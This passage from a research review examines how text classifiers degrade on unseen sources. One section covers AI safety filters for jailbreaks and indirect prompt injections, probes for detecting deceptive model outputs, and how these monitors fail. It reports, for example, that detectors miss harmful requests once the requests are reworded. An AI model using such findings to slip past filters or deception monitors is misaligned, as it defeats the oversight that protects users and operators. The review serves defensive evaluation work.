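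The experiment is therefore weak evidence about any of the four splits. The political and credibility splits are also limited because they separated only the mainstream outlets. Faye and colleagues divided the propaganda articles at random, so the same propaganda sites could appear in both training and test data.

### New reviewers on Amazon and Yelp

The gap should be smaller for reviewers than for publishers, because there are many more reviewers and one person can give some products one star and others five. Koh and colleagues trained models to predict star ratings, then tested them on new reviews by the same people and on reviews by people absent from training. They assigned reviewers to the two groups at random, so the groups' ratings should be about equally hard to predict.

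| | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in training | 1,252 | 11,856 |
| Reviews in training | 245,502 | 1,000,104 |
| Average accuracy, seen reviewers | 74.7% | 70.9% |
| Average accuracy, unseen reviewers | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy at the 10th percentile, seen reviewers | 57.3% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy at the 10th percentile, unseen reviewers | 53.8% | 56.0% |

The drop on Amazon is small but probably real. It averages 2.8 points, and a second comparison, on the validation sets, gave 3.0. The benchmark also lists a much larger gap of 18.1 points for this dataset, which is the difference between the average and the 10th percentile among unseen reviewers. That gap measures how unevenly the model performs across people, and chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%.

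On Yelp, accuracy did not drop for unseen reviewers. It was slightly higher for them in the test sets and almost the same for both groups in the validation sets (70.6% for seen reviewers, 70.5% for unseen). With 1,600 reviewers in each group, the difference has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so a real drop of even one point is unlikely. The 10th percentile is less sensitive here because each person supplied 25 test reviews, so individual accuracy changes in steps of 4 points and a smaller change might not show.

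The Yelp training data had nine times as many reviewers as the Amazon data and fewer reviews from each, an average of 84 compared with 196. A model would therefore gain less from learning one reviewer's habits, such as giving four stars to anything satisfactory. This may explain why only Amazon shows a drop, but the two tests also used different models and kinds of review.

### App feedback

Devine, Koh and Blincoe (2021) trained a small version of BERT to find bug reports and feature requests in seven datasets of app reviews, tweets and forum posts. Their paper, *Evaluating Software User Feedback Classifiers on Unseen Apps, Datasets, and Metadata*, reports tests on held-out sources of two different sizes. In six of the datasets, they compared a random split with one that held out whole apps.

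F1 was lower on unseen apps in 9 of the 11 comparisons, and the average change was a drop of 0.07. The paper concludes that unseen apps make no meaningful difference in most cases, because only 4 of the 11 differences were statistically significant. But with only five folds per comparison, a significance test can easily miss a drop of 0.07. In the dataset with the most apps, 705, F1 did not drop for either task. The largest drops, 0.19 for bug reports and 0.20 for feature requests, were in a dataset with 14 apps and only 707 reviews.

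New datasets were harder than new apps. The table gives F1 averaged over the test datasets.

| Training data | Bug reports | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| All the other datasets | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset | 0.40 | 0.15 |

For bug reports, most of the drop in the second row comes from a change of platform. Leaving one of the five sets of app reviews out of training lowered F1 on that set only from 0.72 to 0.68, since the other four remained. For the tweets and the forum posts, which had no other dataset from the same kind of platform, average F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.42.

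### Mental health, bots and arguments

A classifier trained on a single collection can fail badly on another platform. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes models that sort posts into four mental-health categories. Their AUC was 0.983 to 0.987 on the collection they were trained on, but 0.637 to 0.685 on Reddit and 0.596 to 0.611 on Twitter. Different class frequencies or thresholds can't explain the drop, because neither affects AUC. But the categories are only stand-ins for clinical diagnoses, so some of the drop may come from labels that mean different things in different collections.

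In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) held out one group of automated Twitter accounts at a time. Many of these groups were botnets, meaning accounts controlled by the same operator. The classifiers used 30 statistics about each account, such as its number of followers and how similar its tweets were to each other, but not the words in the tweets. The researchers report results for 13 groups, with 500 accounts sampled from each.

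The classifiers caught an average of 58% of a test group's bots when training included no accounts from that group, and 92% of the remaining bots when it included 256. Echeverría and colleagues compare 57.5% with 94.3%, but the second figure is probably accuracy over the whole test set, including real users, because it hardly varies from one group to another.

Results for individual groups also varied widely around the average. The classifiers caught 97% of the accounts in one unseen botnet but less than 1% of those in a group that retweeted an Italian politician. With eight example accounts from that group, the figure rose to 72%, and with 32 it rose to 95%. For a group of spam accounts, 32 examples raised it from 2% to only 49%. All these figures are recall, because the tests on single groups included no real users.

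In argument mining, a classifier decides whether a sentence expresses an argument. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, took 850 arguments and 850 other sentences from each of 17 datasets. The best model for each dataset averaged a macro-F1 of 0.79 when trained on that dataset. When trained on the other 16 datasets instead, the four models averaged between 0.63 and 0.66, although they had 16 times as much training data.

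The size of the drop depends heavily on the dataset. The best score fell only from 0.68 to 0.66 for company earnings calls, but from 0.96 to 0.57 for one set of online debates. The labels in the debate set depend on five markers: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". A model trained on that set can learn this rule almost perfectly, but the other datasets define arguments differently, so training on them doesn't reward learning it.

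Feger and colleagues also found signs that the models used subject matter as a shortcut. They removed punctuation and function words, including linking words such as "because", which together made up about half of each sentence. For three of the four models, this lowered the average score across all pairs of training and test datasets by at most 0.02. Those models had apparently relied mainly on what a sentence was about rather than on how the argument was made.

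### The studies side by side

All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100. The argument-mining score with the source in training comes from the best model on each dataset, and the app figures are averages over six datasets.

| Task and measure | Unit held out | Number of sources | Labels within a source | Source in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics of news, macro-F1 | Outlet | 73 | 97% the same | 80 | 36 |
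| Reliability of news, accuracy | Site | Over 60 | All the same | 97 | 80 |
| Twitter bots, recall | Group of bots | 13 | All the same | 92 | 58 |
| Mental-health posts, AUC | Platform or collection | 3 | Varied | 98–99 | 60–69 |
| Arguments, macro-F1 | Dataset | 17 | Half and half | 79 | 63–66 |
| Bug reports, F1 | Dataset | 7 | Varied | 68 | 60 |
| Bug reports, F1 | App | 7 to 705 per dataset | Varied | 71 | 65 |
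| Amazon ratings, accuracy | Reviewer | 1,252 in training | Varied | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| Yelp ratings, accuracy | Reviewer | 11,856 in training | Varied | 70.9 | 71.5 |

Because the measures differ, the drops are easier to compare as a share of each classifier's advantage over guessing. The reliability classifier lost about a third of that advantage, the argument classifiers about half, and the mental-health classifiers between three fifths and four fifths. Measured by accuracy, BERT lost all of its advantage when predicting the politics of unseen outlets.

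### Does the source predict the label?

The contrast between publishers and reviewers supports the idea that the gap is larger when the source predicts the label better, but it does not explain the order of the rows in between. The source predicts the label slightly better in the reliability data than in the political data, yet the gap is much smaller in the reliability data. This may be because unreliable sites share more features, such as sensational headlines, than outlets with the same politics do.

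Argument mining is a clearer exception. Half the sentences in every dataset were arguments, so recognising the dataset gave no clue to the label, but scores still fell by 13 to 16 points. The mental-health models learned from a single collection, so they could not have gained by telling collections apart. In both cases, the likely causes are cues that work only within one collection and labels whose meanings differ between collections. Similarly, abuse detectors lost only about 3 points on new topics labelled under shared guidelines, but usually far more on new datasets.

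The bot results show that the link between source and label also does little to predict which new sources will be hard to classify. All 13 groups contained only bots, so an account's group was enough to determine its label, but recall on unseen groups ranged from under 1% to 97%. Recall depended on whether the new accounts behaved like any of the bots in training.

### How many sources are enough?

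Koh and colleagues provide the best evidence that variety helps, because they kept the amount of training data constant. They trained one model on Amazon book reviews and another on the same number of reviews from four product categories, including books. The second model was more accurate on 20 of 23 new categories, and its average accuracy across all 23 was 1.5 points higher. In the app and argument studies, models trained on many datasets also transferred better than models trained on one, but they had more training data too.

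The gap depends on more than the number of sources. When Baly and colleagues excluded the test outlets from training, 46 outlets remained, more than the number of datasets in the argument or app studies, but BERT still failed. When nearly every article has its outlet's label, an outlet is close to a single example of a political leaning, however many articles it supplies. The 22,969 training articles therefore amounted to only about 15 examples of each leaning. A reviewer who gives both good and bad ratings is different, because their reviews show how wording changes with the rating while the author stays the same.

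A developer can therefore learn something about the likely gap before collecting data from a new source. The simplest check is to count how many texts have their source's most common label. If nearly all do, the developer can repeat the shuffling test that Zhou and colleagues used. A classifier that scores about as well on shuffled labels as on real ones can recognise the sources. Only a test on held-out sources can then show whether it has learned anything else.

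## Language models and AI safety filters on unseen datasets

A developer can keep a forum out of a classifier's training data, but many classifiers now build on large language models whose pretraining data may include that forum. Developers pretrain these models to predict the next word in text from much of the public web. A test on the forum is still useful if the pretraining data contained the comments but not the moderators' labels. In published tests, the scores of prompted language models usually drop less on new datasets than those of classifiers trained on labelled examples, partly because they start lower. Researchers also propose safety filters that use a language model's internal activations, but the scores of such detectors have often dropped much more.

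### What pretraining may have included

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, distinguish text contamination, where a model was trained on the test texts, from text-label contamination, where it was trained on their correct labels too. They consider text contamination highly likely for most hate-speech datasets, which consist of public posts. A test can still be valid in that case, because a company that uses the model on another public forum may also benefit from the model having seen that forum's posts in training. Text-label contamination is worse because the model can score well by recalling labels, which won't help on a new forum.

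| Pretraining data included | Example | What the test score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither texts nor labels | Comments posted after the model's training data ended | Performance on a new source |
| Texts only | The archive of a public forum | Performance on familiar language with unfamiliar labels |
| Facts about the source | Articles that call an outlet conservative | Partly the source's reputation |
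| Texts and labels | A published dataset | Possibly memory of the answers |

Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked three language models to classify news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative. Naming the source in the prompt could shift the answer towards that source's politics, even when the item leaned another way. Holding an outlet out of the labelled training data does not remove what a language model has already learned about it.

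If the pretraining data are public, a developer can search them for near-copies of the test texts. For closed models, the only evidence is the model's behaviour. Membership inference relies on the fact that a model tends to find text from its training data more predictable. For a text of T tokens (words or parts of words), the average surprise is

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

A text may be easy for a model to predict because the model was trained on it, or only because it is full of stock phrases. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes tests based on predictability as noisy for single texts. Dataset inference therefore combines the scores over a whole test set and compares them with scores for texts that cannot have been in the training data. These texts need to resemble the test set closely, since comments from another forum or a later year may be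 harder to predict simply because they are different. Auditors can also check whether the model reproduces test items when prompted. But *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which likelihood signals were weak for modern models and small changes of wording changed the result. Finding no contamination is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Seeing the test data during pretraining usually raises a language model's score, so a low score on a supposedly unseen dataset is still a warning. Comparing versions of one pretrained model is also fairly safe, because they were all pretrained on the same web pages. The best way to estimate performance on new text directly is to test on data published after the model's training data ended.

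### Prompted and fine-tuned models in 2023

Fine-tuning trains a model further on labelled examples, whereas a prompted model receives only an instruction, sometimes with a few examples. Without examples, it has no labelled training source and therefore no observed drop. Calderon and colleagues put four examples in the prompt, drawn from either the test source or another source. The table compares the average F1 of GPT-4 with that of the best fine-tuned model for each task.

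| Task | Fine-tuned, same source | Fine-tuned, new source | GPT-4, same source | GPT-4, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Natural language inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |

GPT-4's scores dropped less than the other model's on all three tasks, but it was clearly better on new sources only for sentiment. On aspect-based sentiment, the two models scored almost the same on new sources, and GPT-4's drop was small because it also did badly with examples from the test source.

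In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a benchmark called BOSS and found larger advantages for prompted models. A model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews classified 91% of Amazon reviews correctly, but only 47%, 50% and 75% of texts in three other sentiment datasets. GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, scored 86% on Amazon and 74%, 68% and 77% on the others. The choice of datasets favours GPT-3.5, because Yuan and colleagues preferred test datasets on which a fine-tuned model's performance had dropped the most.

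Their toxicity results are less convincing.

| Accuracy | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Civil Comments | 88.6% | 50.7% | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 76.1% | 80.6% | 52.7% | 72.8% |

One other model in the study scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while another scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two models' scores on each dataset add up to about 100%, which suggests that the first flagged almost everything and the second almost nothing. If so, flagging nothing would match the fine-tuned model on Civil Comments, and flagging everything would match GPT-3.5 on AdvCivil. The ToxiGen result is better evidence that GPT-3.5 transfers well, but GPT-3, an earlier model from the same company, generated ToxiGen's texts.

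### Hate speech with newer models

Edman and colleagues combined 36 English datasets to fine-tune Qwen3, a 4-billion-parameter language model. They tested it on nine of the datasets and, for each of the nine, also trained a version without that dataset. All versions share the same pretraining, so contamination is unlikely to explain the differences between them. The table averages the models' scores, mostly macro-F1, over the 15 classification tasks in the test.

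| Model | Five yes-or-no tasks (hateful, offensive or sexist) | Ten tasks with finer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, prompted only | 67.4 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted only | 74.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3, trained without the test dataset | 73.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3, trained on all datasets | 78.2 | 67.4 |

Training on the other datasets improved Qwen3's scores in both columns. Leaving out the test dataset lowered the score by 5 points on the broad labels and 17 on the finer ones, such as the kind or target of abuse. This agrees with the earlier finding that general labels transfer better. The largest loss was on a pair of tasks from SemEval 2019, where the score fell from 80.0 to 29.3. One of the two tasks is to decide whether a tweet is targeted. Under the SemEval guidelines, only attacks on an individual count as targeted, while in some of the other datasets attacks on groups count too.

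GPT-5-mini faced the same difficulty, because its prompt named the categories without defining them. Adding definitions might have helped, but many of the datasets don't provide usable ones. Both models are also small, and larger ones may transfer better, as *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found for models that turn texts into numerical representations.

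### Classifiers that read a written policy

If the label depends on local rules, a classifier can take those rules as input and estimate P(y | x, policy) instead of P(y | x). One classifier could then serve both the parenting forum and the gaming forum. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a policy is a list of rules, each with an identifier, and the classifier names the rules that an interaction breaks. The identifiers have no fixed meaning, so "rule 3" may forbid threats in one policy and spam in another. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives the policy in one part of the prompt and the text to judge in another.

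A classifier that takes a policy as input needs to be tested on unseen policies as well as unseen texts. If every training policy bans threats, the classifier can learn to flag threats regardless of the policy it is given. The test policies should ideally include pairs that require opposite decisions on the same text.

Results vary widely between benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard was right on 89.3% of cases in one benchmark of user-defined policies and 71.8% in another. *PolicyMem* (2026) compares filters on five datasets with different lists of risks. One filter, Nemotron-Safety-Reasoning, had an F1 for unsafe responses of 0.72 on WildGuardMix and 0.81 on BeaverTails. But its F1 scores for safe responses imply that its accuracy was higher on WildGuardMix, at about 92% compared with 81%. Unsafe responses are rarer in WildGuardMix, at 11% to 19% of the total, which lowers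 the F1 for unsafe responses.

The clearest tests of whether safety filters can follow a changed policy use images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports scores for six existing safety filters under five policies. Their overall scores ranged from 5 to 44, compared with 49 for Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model. Llama Guard scored 100 on one policy and 0 on three others, which suggests that it largely ignored the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) also concludes that existing models often recognise risky content but do not reliably follow a changed policy. Specialised training can therefore make a filter worse at following new rules, though text filters may behave differently.

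### Prompt filters tested on held-out datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* is the most detailed leave-one-dataset-out study of AI safety filters. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two of the datasets for the main test. A language model processes each prompt, and a separate classifier receives the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). For Llama 3.1 8B, the main classifier was a logistic regression on activations from the final layer, taken at the end of the user's message.

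| Language model | AUC, random cross-validation | AUC, datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply 16.9. Part of each gap may come from pooling scores from different classifiers into one AUC. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids that problem. Six of the datasets have official test sets, on which Fomin compares accuracy with and without the same dataset in training.

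| Dataset | Malicious share | Dataset in training | Dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little. The official test sets were no harder than cross-validation, with a pooled AUC of 0.997.

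A second classifier used the activations to identify which of the 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was correct for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Across the collection, about 90% of prompts have their dataset's most common label. By the a × c calculation used for news outlets, a classifier that recognised the dataset and predicted its most common label would therefore be about 87% accurate without learning anything about attacks.

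The collection may invite this shortcut, because 11 of the 17 datasets in the main test contain only one class, but Fomin also found a gap in accuracy on mixed-class datasets. On five of them, the gap averaged 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. The clearest example is Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset gives no clue to the label. Accuracy was still 25 points lower when that dataset was held out.

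Fomin also reports an average gap of 41.1 points when a sixth dataset, BIPIA, is included. This figure cannot be for the main classifier, which was right on 63.1% of BIPIA when that dataset was held out. Its gap on BIPIA is therefore at most 36.9 points, and gaps that are all below 41.1 cannot average 41.1. The figure probably comes from another version of the classifier.

The mixed-class results show that single-class test sets do not cause the whole gap. But the classifiers trained on many single-class datasets, which may have taught them to recognise sources. Training only on mixed-class datasets would test this. Different definitions of "malicious" may also cause some of the gap.

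### Measuring which features depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can inspect the texts that activate each feature. Fomin trained a classifier on these features and calculated the coefficient retention of each feature j:

r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

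Here w_j is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which changes only slightly when most of the datasets are left out one at a time but falls to 0.1 when one particular dataset is left out. The retention is then 0.05, because the weight came almost entirely from that dataset.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights for each model, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). Llama's share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so a developer who checked only that ratio would have considered them useful.

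Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. Mosscap supplies almost all the attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, and six of the shortcuts depend on it. A feature that correctly recognises such attempts would also lose most of its weight if Mosscap were left out.

Removing all 14 shortcuts barely changed average AUC on the held-out mixed-class datasets, which fell from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their sources did not close the gap either.

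### Activation classifiers and prompted filters

Despite the gap, the activation classifier detected certain attacks better than some existing filters did. The table gives the share of malicious prompts detected, with the classifier's threshold set to match each filter's false-alarm rate. Jailbreaks are attempts to get around a model's safety training, and indirect injections are instructions hidden in material such as emails.

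| Filter | False alarms | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Activation classifier | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| Activation classifier | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

The classifier had not trained on the dataset under test, but Fomin set its threshold on the same harmless datasets used to measure the false-alarm rates, which gives the classifier a small advantage. The prompted model detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four versions of its prompt it used. The version that reached 93% wrongly flagged 19% of harmless prompts. A developer who picks the prompt that works best on the test dataset is choosing settings on the test source, even without any training.

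None of these tests covers attackers who adapt to the filter. A small drop on held-out datasets is therefore no guarantee of security.

### Detectors of harmful requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested activation classifiers trained on much less varied data. The training examples came from one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions, so each example's dataset determined its label. Across seven language models, accuracy was at least 98.8% on new examples from the same two datasets. The classifiers caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unseen collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

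An unsuitable threshold cannot fully explain this. One classifier based on Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench requests but about 10% of the harmless instructions in another unseen dataset. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the edited requests from two of the datasets, the classifiers labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The classifiers therefore relied heavily on how the requests were phrased.

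More varied training data helps, but less than it may seem. For Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues' classifiers caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the training data, while Fomin's caught 91%. But Fomin's training data included HarmBench, which is similar to AdvBench. Fomin's classifier caught 45% when both collections were left out of training, which is a fairer figure to compare. Wang and colleagues' classifiers averaged 11% and 35%.

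The same language models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a request was harmful, answering correctly for 96.5% to 100% of each dataset. HarmBench and AdvBench are public, so the models may have seen these requests with their labels. The prompt matters too, since Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 99% of the requests in both collections in this study but 86% in Fomin's.

### Detectors of deception

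Deception detectors use activations to predict whether a language model's output is honest. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), detectors trained on any one of five types of true and false statement also worked on the other four. They did poorly when a model told users what they wanted to hear, or when the prompt told it to play a dishonest person, so that making a true statement meant disobeying the prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 detectors on ten datasets and found that the best training prompt varied by dataset. It recommends separate detectors for narrowly defined kinds of deception.

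A detector can transfer poorly even when the activations contain the relevant information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reduced a model's activations to the 100 directions along which they varied most in a role-playing dataset. Detectors trained on each of three other datasets could still separate honest from deceptive responses using only those directions. A detector trained on role-playing could therefore fail on those datasets by relying on the wrong part of the available information.

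Even a detector that ranks new cases well may miss many of them at an acceptable false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a detector of false statements on records of Gemini agents at work, using activations from a different model that had read the records. The AUC was 0.979, but with a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, the detector caught 56.8% of the deceptive records, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even a 2% rate per turn would produce frequent false alarms in long tasks. If errors on different turns were independent, an honest agent would trigger at least one alarm in about 64% of 50-turn tasks.

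## Training methods tested on unseen sources

The most dependable ways to improve a classifier on a new source are to train it on more varied data and to label some texts from that source. Specialised training methods, many of them designed to make a classifier ignore a text's source, have rarely beaten ordinary training by a margin larger than the variation in their results between sources. In several experiments that report a gain, the test data also influenced the choice of a setting.

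### Ordinary training and group DRO

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) gave every method the same tuning effort in their tests on images. When they chose settings using data from the training sources, no method beat ordinary training by more than about a percentage point on average.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error on the worst source instead of the average error. During training, it gives more weight to whichever source currently has the highest error, so that the classifier approaches

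min_f max_d R_d(f)

where d runs over the training sources. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested it on the two main text datasets in WILDS. They also tested IRM, V-REx (which penalises differences in error between sources) and their own method, FeAT, which repeatedly trains on the examples that the current model gets wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent.

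| Training method | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon, reviewer at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.5 | 51.1 |
| Group DRO | 69.5 | 52.0 |
| IRM | 68.8 | 52.0 |
| V-REx | 69.0 | 52.4 |
| FeAT, then ordinary | 68.1 | 52.9 |
| FeAT, then group DRO | 71.3 | 52.6 |

Group DRO's 14-point gain on CivilComments is far larger than the variation between training runs, and Koh and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021. But the demographic groups in that test all appear in training, so the method is protecting against a change in the proportions of familiar groups. On the Amazon data, where the test reviewers are new, group DRO raises 10th-percentile accuracy by 0.9 points. That measure moves in steps of 1.3 points, or one review in 75, and the published averages are consistent with three training runs per method. The gain therefore amounts to one more correct review in two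 of the three runs.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary training learns both shortcuts and lasting cues, and learns the better predictor of the training labels faster. IRM can then strengthen the lasting cues relative to the shortcuts, but it can't learn cues that ordinary training missed. They prove this for a simple two-layer network. Consistent with this, retraining only the last layer of an ordinary CivilComments classifier, on extra data without the shortcut, raised accuracy on the worst group to 77.3%. The same step on Amazon lowered the score to 48.0%.

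### Seven remedies for prompt classifiers

Fomin tried seven remedies on the detectors of malicious prompts, six with Llama 3.1 8B and one with Gemma 3 27B. In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to predict which dataset a prompt came from, using the classifier's internal representation, while the classifier learns a representation that makes this prediction fail. Subspace projection removes the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. The table shows the change in overall accuracy on held-out datasets.

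| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Giving every attack category the same total weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Deleting 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

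None of these methods comes close to eliminating the 12.5-point accuracy gap on the mixed-class datasets. Class balancing was unlikely to help because the original classifier already used it.

The two gains are also doubtful. Fomin identified Gemma's shortcut features by their coefficient retention, which depends partly on a classifier trained on all the datasets, including the one later used for testing. The test labels therefore seem to have influenced which features he deleted. For domain-adversarial training, he found no settings that both raised overall accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds. Accuracy rose by 13 points on the BIPIA dataset but fell by 9 on Mosscap.

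The loss from subspace projection predicts the result on a new source no more reliably. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of emails with hidden instructions, and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, where the instructions are hidden in the output of software tools. These changes are so far apart that the mean change across all 17 datasets has a standard error of at least 2.4 points, whatever happened on the other 15. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better settings may exist, but a developer would have to find them without looking at the new source.

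### Why hiding the source can hide the label

Subspace projection can do harm because the directions that identify a dataset may also help to identify an attack. Let w be the weights of the safety classifier and P the projection onto the 16 deleted directions. The share of the classifier's weight that the deletion removes is

‖Pw‖² / ‖w‖²

The 16 directions that Fomin deleted contained 9.2% of it, compared with an average of 0.4% for 16 random directions out of 4,096. Deleting 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by 0.02 points on average, so losing 16 directions did not in itself noticeably affect accuracy.

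The opposite results on LLMail and InjecAgent are plausible because the deletion does not distinguish between directions that only identify a source and directions that are also good evidence of an attack. A direction that detects the layout of an email identifies LLMail but is poor evidence of an attack, whereas one that detects a command inside tool output would identify InjecAgent and also be good evidence of an attack.

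Even without such overlap, hiding the source conflicts with accurate classification when the sources have different shares of abusive comments, because a classifier that can't tell two sources apart has to flag the same share of both. A developer can avoid this by hiding the source only within each class, so that the second network compares abusive comments only with other abusive comments. That requires sources with both classes, which most of Fomin's datasets lack.

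### Separating intent from style

Causal methods divide a text's representation into parts and base the decision on only one of them. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) describes CADET, which has separate parts for the author's motivation, the target, the style and the context, and bases its prediction on the motivation part. During training, it switches the style part between explicit and implicit and penalises any change in the prediction.

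Zhao and colleagues trained CADET on explicit hate and tested it on implicit hate in four datasets. Its F1 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the earlier causal method HateWATCH and 0.60 for RoBERTa. CADET also had the highest average when trained on implicit hate and tested on explicit hate. These tests hold out a style within each dataset, so they do not show whether CADET generalises to new platforms.

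The comparison has other weaknesses. The scores are labelled macro-F1, but RoBERTa's match F1 for the hateful class alone. On one dataset, RoBERTa has a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 1.00, as flagging every post would give, so a different threshold might have improved its score considerably. CADET's training objective has nine weighted terms. The paper also doesn't specify whether the validation data used for early stopping included the held-out style. If it did, the test style influenced training.

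It is also unclear which parts of CADET matter. Removing only the penalty for style changes lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75 in one test, but removing that penalty and six other terms lowered it only to 0.89. In a further test, CADET scored 0.76 and HateWATCH scored 0.68 on 375 explicitly hateful posts that GPT-4 had reworded as implicit ones. Because all the posts are hateful, the test can't show whether CADET also flags harmless posts with similar wording.

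### More varied and synthetic data

Training on more varied sources has stronger evidence behind it than the specialised methods do, partly because some experiments keep the amount of data constant. In one such experiment, Koh and colleagues gained 1.5 points on new Amazon categories by making the training data more varied. Capping the number of texts per author is another way to add variety.

Developers can also use generated texts to make training data more varied. For *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight language models wrote comments about 34 identity groups from the viewpoints of many imagined speakers. Six automated judges labelled the comments, and the final training set contains 67,452 of them, half hateful. The researchers tested detectors on three datasets of human-written text (HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech) and one of text written by language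 models (HateBenchSet).

A detector trained on 2,000 texts about one identity group, all from one generator, had an average F1 of 64.5. With the same number of texts spread across 34 groups and eight generators, average F1 rose to 72.6, about the same as the 72.4 from 10,000 texts about five groups from one generator. Adding the other seven generators while keeping the total at 10,000 texts raised F1 to 76.4.

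The synthetic data helped existing detectors much less. The table gives the change in F1 after further training on the full set.

| Existing detector | All four test sets | The three human-written sets |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +0.5 | −0.8 |

Most of the improvement is on HateBenchSet, which, like the new training data, is machine-written and covers the same 34 groups. Zhang and colleagues report that all four average gains are statistically significant, but their tests account only for variation between training runs. Cardiff-RoBERTa gained 4.4 points on HateBenchSet and lost 6.2 on Davidson, so its mean gain of 0.5 across the four test sets has a standard error of 2.3. The researchers also used HateXplain to decide how many judges had to agree before a comment was labelled hateful,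 so one of the test sets influenced the training labels.

Training on the synthetic data more clearly helped Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model. It raised the model's F1 by 7.2 to 8.2 points over prompting alone on every test set, a gain much larger than the variation between test sets.

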